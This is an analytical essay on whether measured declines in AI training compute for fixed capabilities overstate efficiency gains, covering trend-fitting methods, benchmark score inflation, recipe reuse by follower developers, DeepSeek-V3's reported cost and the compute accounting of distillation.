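# Do cheap reproductions overstate how fast AI training costs fall? Distillation, follower advantage and benchmark contamination

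## How the falling cost of a fixed capability is measured

Researchers use training compute as a measure of what an AI model cost to train. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train the model. For language models, the standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active on each token (word fragment), times the number of tokens in the training data. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

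The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls fast. About seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which performed better and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on the same tests. The compute used to generate those extra tokens offsets part of the saving, but measures of training compute don't include it.

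The cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, excludes most of what a developer spends before release. Development cost also includes the experiments, failed runs, data generation and other research that came first. Public estimates nearly always describe the final run, and usually only pre-training, its first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. They tend to omit post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason.

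"Algorithmic progress" can mean either of two quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the smallest amount of training compute that anyone uses to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the gain in capability at the frontier that comes from better methods and data rather than from more compute. A chart of released models shows catch-up progress, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute.

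Measured falls in training cost can overstate efficiency gains because most of the evidence comes from followers, developers who reach a capability after another developer has shown it. Suppose a follower matches the leader's year-old model with a tenth of the compute. If the follower could have done this had no stronger model existed, it has found an efficiency gain that the leader could in principle use to build a more capable model. If it needed the leader's published recipe, or the leader's outputs as training data, then some of the tenfold saving is available only to followers.

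The source of the saving hardly matters for predicting how soon many groups will be able to afford a given capability, since they will usually have stronger models to learn from. But it matters a great deal for predicting how far the leading developers will get on a fixed budget.

### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The direct way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a capability level, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time then gives the rate of decline. On a base-10 scale, a slope of minus one per year means that compute falls tenfold each year.

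In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 24 December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level fell for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at the time was a plain average of ten tests. The levels were scores of at least 5, at least 10 and so on up to 65. The median slope across levels implies a 16-fold fall in compute each year. An average using weights that Scher set by judgement implies a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60 in the title. After also considering other work, Scher arrived at an overall estimate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

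That interval is wide because the slope is about 9× a year at one level and about 30,000× at another, and each line runs through at most eight models. The 30,000× slope is for the level of 45, where the line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate. The slope is so steep because the first model to reach that level used much more compute than it needed, not because efficiency improved by an order of magnitude in a week.

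Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had compensated for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted figure fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. The slope at level 45 stays above 3,000× a year even without Grok 3, so that model alone does not explain the problem at that level. The rerun does not rule out Shah's other suggestion, that catching up with an inefficient leader is different from catching up with an efficient one and that a single average describes neither case.

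Underestimates of a model's compute distort the trend more than overestimates do, because the method always selects the lowest compute figure available. An overestimated model usually drops out unless it came first. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few faulty entries. The bias probably grows with the number of models, since the minimum of many noisy estimates is lower than the minimum of a few. The data also contain few weak early models, so GPT-4 appears as the first to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-4 surely used more compute than was needed to score 5, even in early 2023, so any line that starts from it begins too high.

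Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran nearly the same procedure on a different capability scale, with narrow capability bands instead of Scher's minimum scores. Their ten bands gave yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They put the exercise in an appendix and called it quite unreliable, as one of their examples shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that pair alone would imply an improvement of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, times.

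### Separating methods from compute

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues first built the capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as a function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. They estimated capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of this scale.

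Next they related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If two models have the same C, then k log F₁ + b₁ = k log F₂ + b₂, so F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k). A rise in b from b₁ to b₂ therefore divides the compute needed to reach the same C by this factor.

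The estimate of k comes from comparing models within the same family, where the developer kept the recipe fixed and varied the size. This separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Three of Meta's families had enough data, and their average slope is k = 0.168. The value of b was then calculated for each model, and among models at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. This gives exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or about 6× a year, as an estimate of frontier progress expressed in compute. On the same scale as b, the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods and data account for roughly half of the advance and more compute for the rest.

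Everything hangs on k, which rests on twelve models:

| Model family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress in the model. Ho and colleagues could not explain Llama 3.1's low slope and trusted it less, but they had no strong reason to drop it. The central estimate excludes models they knew were distilled (trained on another model's outputs). Including those models makes it about 5×.

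Before 2025 the usual estimate was 3× a year. It came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covered only pre-training. The newer, higher estimates include at least some of the gains from post-training, so they do not by themselves show that progress has sped up. Ho later reviewed these numbers in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he called the evidence "pretty shoddy". It seems safe to say that the cost falls several-fold a year, but much higher estimates depend on the method used.

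Two sources of error are unrelated to followers. First, laboratories differ in the quality of their methods and choose their compute with that quality in mind. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) estimates, in a first-pass calculation, that this could have made the 2024 study overstate the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold. Second, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports training experiments in which the largest gains depended on scale, so a single yearly factor cannot hold for both small and large models.

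### What an inflated score does to the estimate

The equation also shows how much an inflated benchmark score can distort estimates of efficiency. Suppose a model's measured capability is d units above its real capability, C, perhaps because its developer trained it on tasks that resemble the tests. The analyst sees C + d, attributes the excess to better methods, and raises b by d, which multiplies apparent efficiency by exp(d/k). Because k is small, modest inflation has a large effect. With k = 0.168, an excess of 0.1 units multiplies apparent efficiency by 1.8.

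Ho and colleagues provide a rough indication of the size of d. They compared models' estimated capability on benchmarks whose results AI laboratories publish with their capability on benchmarks that the laboratories ignore. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of that size often enough that the result is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the difference would double apparent efficiency.

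Score inflation that doubles every model's apparent efficiency does not change the estimated growth rate. If every model's score is too high by the same 0.12 units, every b is also too high by 0.12, so b still rises by 0.297 a year and the estimate stays at 6× a year. Inflation distorts the trend only if it changes over time. For example, if the true rate is 6× a year and inflation grows by 0.1 units a year, the measured rise in b is 0.397 a year and the estimate becomes exp(0.397/0.168), or about 11× a year. If the measured 0.297 already includes 0.1 of growing inflation, the true rate is a little over 3× a year. These examples only illustrate how sensitive the estimate is, since nobody has established that inflation grows at this pace.

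The direct method has its own weakness here. Its lines often start with a leader and continue with followers. If the followers' scores are inflated and the leader's is not, the first step down the line is too steep, even when all the followers' scores are inflated equally. Scher's lines run through only two to eight models, so this error can affect their slope, whereas it would have little effect on a line through twenty.

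Uncounted compute has a similar effect, but without the division by k. If a follower used three times as much compute as the published figure, its apparent efficiency is three times too high. If the uncounted share grows over time, efficiency also appears to improve faster than it does.

### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher attached a testable prediction to the estimate, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the reference point. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released that model on 29 September 2025. Its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its index score in Scher's data was 65.9. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute behind any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah, who also co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, answered with 3 × 10²³ and an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.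 The two nearly agreed on what the chart would show, but Shah expected it to overstate real catch-up progress, partly because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks.

Neither forecast can be settled as worded, because the index they use has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version behind the forecasts ended in December 2025. The next version, in January 2026, replaced three of the ten tests, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. On 6 August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model at any price then scored 65. More tests changed in September. Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 37 in April in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* (2026), but 30 in Artificial Analysis' later *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

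That small model still allows a rough check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. A hosted version of the Alibaba model, released five months later with about 3 billion parameters active at a time, also scores 144, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page. If it took about as much compute as Alibaba's earlier model of that shape, roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, then the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had fallen about fivefold by February 2026. That drop is within both intervals but smaller than both central forecasts, with seven months of the forecast period left. The compute figure is a guess based on the earlier model, and it would be higher if the newer model was trained on more text or had longer post-training.

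Matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp may also be easier than meeting the target in the forecasts. The model's ten test results on LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* page average 57, well below 65.9. According to Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek released a successor, plain V3.2, on 1 December 2025. Scher's data date from 17 December, so the higher score may belong to the successor. Qwen3.5 35B A3B has published results for seven of the ten old tests. If it equalled DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the other three, it would score about 64 on the old index, just under 65.9.

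Most of that improvement comes from a simulation of telephone-company customer support, where the Alibaba model scored 89% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 34%. This test accounts for 55 of the 73 points by which the Alibaba model leads in total across the seven tests.

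## What followers save by reusing recipes that others found

Before a leading developer starts a final training run, it has to find out which methods, data and settings work at large scale. A follower can skip part of that search and save a lot of money, but little of the saving shows up in a chart of training compute, because the chart counts only final runs.

Followers learn what works in several ways. Developers publish papers and release open-weight models, whose structure anyone can inspect. Researchers gossip and change employers. Engineers study a rival's model and work out how the rival probably built it. Even just knowing that someone has reached a goal helps, because a follower can then commit to it.

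How much a follower saves depends on how much it learns about the original work. A detailed paper lets it skip most of the failed experiments, but if it knows only that the result is possible, it still has to run many experiments of its own. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about the training. Several developers still had reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which also reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

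Leading developers guard this knowledge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, draws on confidential evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

### How much research a follower could skip

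In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on research compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed this spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. They then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that each Chinese company released. Because developers pay for a model's research months before its release, Denain and Wu set the release window one quarter later than the spending window.

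To turn operations into dollars, they used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million.

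| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures show how much a follower could save without training more efficiently. Suppose a leader spends $4.5 billion on research and $500 million on the final training run. A follower that skips the research and repeats the run exactly spends a tenth as much. Both runs use the same recipe and the same number of operations, so a chart of training compute would show no fall. The tenfold saving appears only if the follower's final run is compared with the leader's total spending on research and training.

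If followers skip much of the search, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has also accused it of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's even though it spent about a twentieth as much. It may have done more original research than MiniMax, or had to repeat experiments whose results rivals kept secret. We can't tell which from the spending figures. A low share also doesn't prove that a company skipped nothing, since it may have saved money on one search and spent it on another.

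Even MiniMax's higher share is uncertain. A large part of it comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the final runs of the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those runs. The article gives utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, and halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

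The study covers three companies, with about one year of data for each. That is enough to support the claim that most research compute goes to something other than final runs, but it provides very little evidence about how much followers save.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known cheap reproduction is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

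The figure is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-times rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported hours, the chips had to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is typical for a large training run.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the cost leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. The $5.6 million covers the final run of a single model, whereas OpenAI's $5 billion, about 900 times as much, covers a year of research compute at a much larger company. OpenAI's spending on final runs alone was about 90 times DeepSeek's figure, and it paid for several models, including the very large GPT-4.5. If DeepSeek divided its compute the way the three companies in the table did, the compute behind DeepSeek-V3 cost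 between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it divided its compute.

Comparing training compute avoids the mismatch. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, a tenfold difference. The o1 estimate is speculative and rests on the assumption that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. If so, pre-training accounts for most of both totals, and the difference arises mainly because DeepSeek used less compute to train its base model. We can therefore learn almost nothing from it about what DeepSeek saved by knowing that reasoning models work.

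### What the methods cost to find

Some of the research that DeepSeek left out of its figure is documented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's final run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, which a researcher can check without training a whole model. A method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once took the most, at 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP.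 Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year.

All 36 together come to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's final run. The five that DeepSeek developed itself come to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of that run. This seems hard to reconcile with companies spending 77% to 90% of their research compute on something other than final runs.

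This is probably because published experiments are a small part of research. Barnett counted only experiments that appear in the papers, so the catalogue omits failed ideas, early exploration, much of the later work to check that a method still helps at larger scale, and anything closed developers kept private. Research budgets cover all of this, along with data generation and models that are never released. So a follower that adopts a published method saves little by not repeating the paper's experiments and far more by not having to test the ideas that failed.

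### A reproduction that fell short

A follower may also look cheap because it has not quite matched the leader. DeepMind revealed the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, in late 2020 but published the full method only in July 2021. By then an academic team had built RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate system, from a rough public description of the architecture.

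Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹. But RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient, although nobody has shown how either system would score with a different amount of compute.

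A chart whose only requirement was a score of 80% would still show compute halving in about seven months, equivalent to a nearly fourfold fall per year. GPT-4 causes the same problem in Scher's data. A narrow capability band would keep the two systems out of the same comparison.

### GPT-2 for $73

Over longer periods, a follower benefits from years of other people's work. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts the cost at about $43,000. His nanochat project trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

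Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested how the 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Lowers training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5× | No |
| Better training data | 8× | Yes |

Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation, and code better fitted to the chips wastes less of their time, but neither reduces the number of operations. On these guesses, training compute fell only 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, well below the older estimate of 3-fold.

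The split is tentative because Byrnes has no experience training language models and did not test the factors, which he chose to multiply to 600. One commenter objected to an earlier version that gave much more weight to optimisation, pointing out that large training runs from 2019 to 2025 all reached between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed. If code improvements contributed less than 2.5×, something else must have contributed more. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so a comparison with it may miss the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

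Better data is the largest factor in Byrnes's split, and a stronger model helped produce that data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages made by the company Hugging Face. To build it, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used the classifier to filter a much larger collection. The $73 doesn't include the compute used to train Llama 3 70B, which by the six-times rule was about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than nanochat could have used in three hours.

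So part of the saving was unavailable in 2019, when no such model existed. The model probably wasn't strictly necessary, though, because people could have rated half a million pages at a minute each in a little over 8,000 hours. That would have cost more than training GPT-2 did, but OpenAI could easily have afforded it. The Llama model made the filter cheap, and anyone can now use the filtered data without paying to filter it again.

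### Leaders learn and improve too

Some of a follower's apparent advantage is a gain for every developer. Once a better method is public, any developer that adopts it, including the one that trained the original model, needs less compute for its next final run. If a follower's final run uses less compute because of a method discovered since the leader's run, the fall in training compute is real, even though the follower did none of the research.

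Leaders copy followers as well. They read academic papers, hire from smaller companies, and can inspect open-weight models. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and richer rivals can use it too. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Copying also takes time, because even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day of release, its own training run might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

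The leaders' own reports suggest that efficiency has also improved a great deal at the frontier, where no developer has a much stronger public model to learn from. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ limit includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

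This is good evidence that better methods matter at the frontier, but it doesn't give a yearly rate. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures. If Anthropic is right, its gains may be larger than those of other leaders.

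In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Since the loss barely changed, most of the gain must have come from later stages, especially reinforcement learning. Estimates limited to pre-training leave out the compute used in those stages. The larger jump came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which it released five months after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic was a leader by then, but it was still building on something OpenAI had shown to be possible.

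## What followers save by training on the outputs of stronger models

Besides copying a leader's methods, a follower can put questions to the leader's model and train on the answers. Researchers call training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) distillation. It distorts a chart of training compute more directly than copying methods does, because the student's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

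### Probabilities and text

In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. After "The capital of Australia is", it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text, "Canberra", more likely, and treats all other tokens as wrong.

In the original form of distillation, the teacher processes the same text as the student, and its probabilities for the next token replace the single correct token as the student's target. The teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 5% and thousands of other tokens almost nothing. The student gets information about the plausible alternatives as well as the answer. Researchers have several explanations for why this helps but no consensus, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

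Followers mostly use a form of distillation that needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of questions and trains the student to predict them token by token, as with any other text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't expose the probabilities the original method requires, so a follower can use that method only with an open-weight teacher or one of its own.

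Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute behind a student into three parts. With the usual approximations, the total is

C = 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student. The second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's data, or to generate that data if the student learns from text the teacher writes. The third is the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of a student's training compute normally include only the first term.

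### The compute behind R1-Distill-Qwen-32B

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six student models, which it made by fine-tuning (further training) open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes only fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI says the students learned from output probabilities. The training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About three quarters of the examples were reasoning problems, with solutions written by an intermediate version of R1.

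R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. If Alibaba trained that model on the same 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5-72B, the compute comes to:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | In the usual count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the Qwen base | 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text, one pass | 6 × 32.5 billion × 4.3 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
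| Writing the text | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Training the teacher, R1 | Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |

Two of these figures are too low. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times, so fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. It also sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only correct ones, so R1 generated more text than the student models were trained on. DeepSeek doesn't report how much more, but says creating the dataset took 5,000 GPU hours, worth about $10,000. That is at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed, which text generation rarely approaches. This upper bound is half a percent of the compute used to train the Qwen base model.

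Leaving out data generation therefore makes almost no difference here, but training the teacher, R1, took more compute than everything in the usual count combined, so omitting it matters a great deal.

Distillation replaced only a stage of this student's post-training, though, and its base model took nearly as much compute as R1 did. DeepSeek tested the alternative by training the same base with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, three to four times as much as fine-tuning on R1's text.

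The resulting model scored lower than the distilled one on all four tests that DeepSeek reported for both: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
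| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

A chart of training compute would show both the distilled 32B model and the one trained by reinforcement learning at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To express the distilled model's higher scores as a compute saving, an analyst has to estimate how much more pre-training an undistilled model would need to match them, and that estimate depends heavily on which test is used.

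How the smallest student compares with GPT-4o depends heavily on the test. With 1.5 billion parameters, it beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests. But it scores 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25% and GPT-4o gets 50%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on programming. The cost of matching GPT-4o would therefore appear to fall very sharply if measured on MATH-500, while on GPQA Diamond this student wouldn't count as a match. Some of its mathematical skill also predates its training on R1's outputs, because DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. The students also write out long solutions where GPT-4o answers directly, so part of their advantage comes from using more compute to answer each question.

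### Paying for the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues tested whether distillation still saves compute when the teacher's compute is counted. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%, then used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute.

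When a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better model than ordinary training up to a certain budget, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up. When a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives the better model. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, because otherwise training a teacher first would work better than training the student directly.

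A developer can still gain overall from distillation if it uses the teacher for several students or also offers it to customers. In the R1 example, counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the 32B student raises the student's total from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Splitting it equally among R1's six students adds only 19%. Counting none of it is also defensible, since DeepSeek built R1 as a product in its own right. When a follower learns from another company's model, its only expense for the teacher is the price of access.

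These experiments covered pre-training on a teacher's output probabilities, with models much smaller than those at the frontier, so they don't show how much a follower saves by fine-tuning on a rival's text. But the follower should still have an advantage there, because someone else has already trained the teacher and the follower can treat it as free. A leader with no stronger model to learn from has to train its own teacher, and benefits from distillation only if that teacher has other uses.

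### How large the saving is

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably lets a follower reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. From the models distilled from R1, Epoch AI inferred that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

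For broad capabilities, Epoch AI's main evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. At equal size, a sixth of the tokens means a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

That sixfold saving doesn't include the cost of making the data. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models). DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours. The chips differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but generating data was a trivial expense for the models distilled from R1 and clearly wasn't for Olmo 3.

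Epoch AI's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on questions that need much factual knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Epoch AI called all this evidence shoddy, partly because Olmo 3 saved tokens while the mini models save parameters.

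*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) shows why savings on one skill don't carry over to others. A single teacher model answered the same 300,000 mathematics questions twice, once briefly and once with long reasoning, and each student model trained on one set of answers. At 3 billion parameters, the student trained on long reasoning scored 12 points higher than the other on open-ended mathematics but 11 points lower on open-ended general questions. At 14 billion parameters, the deficit on general questions shrank to under 2 points. A small student can thus gain on the tested skill while losing ability elsewhere, and a chart based on mathematics tests would show only the gain.

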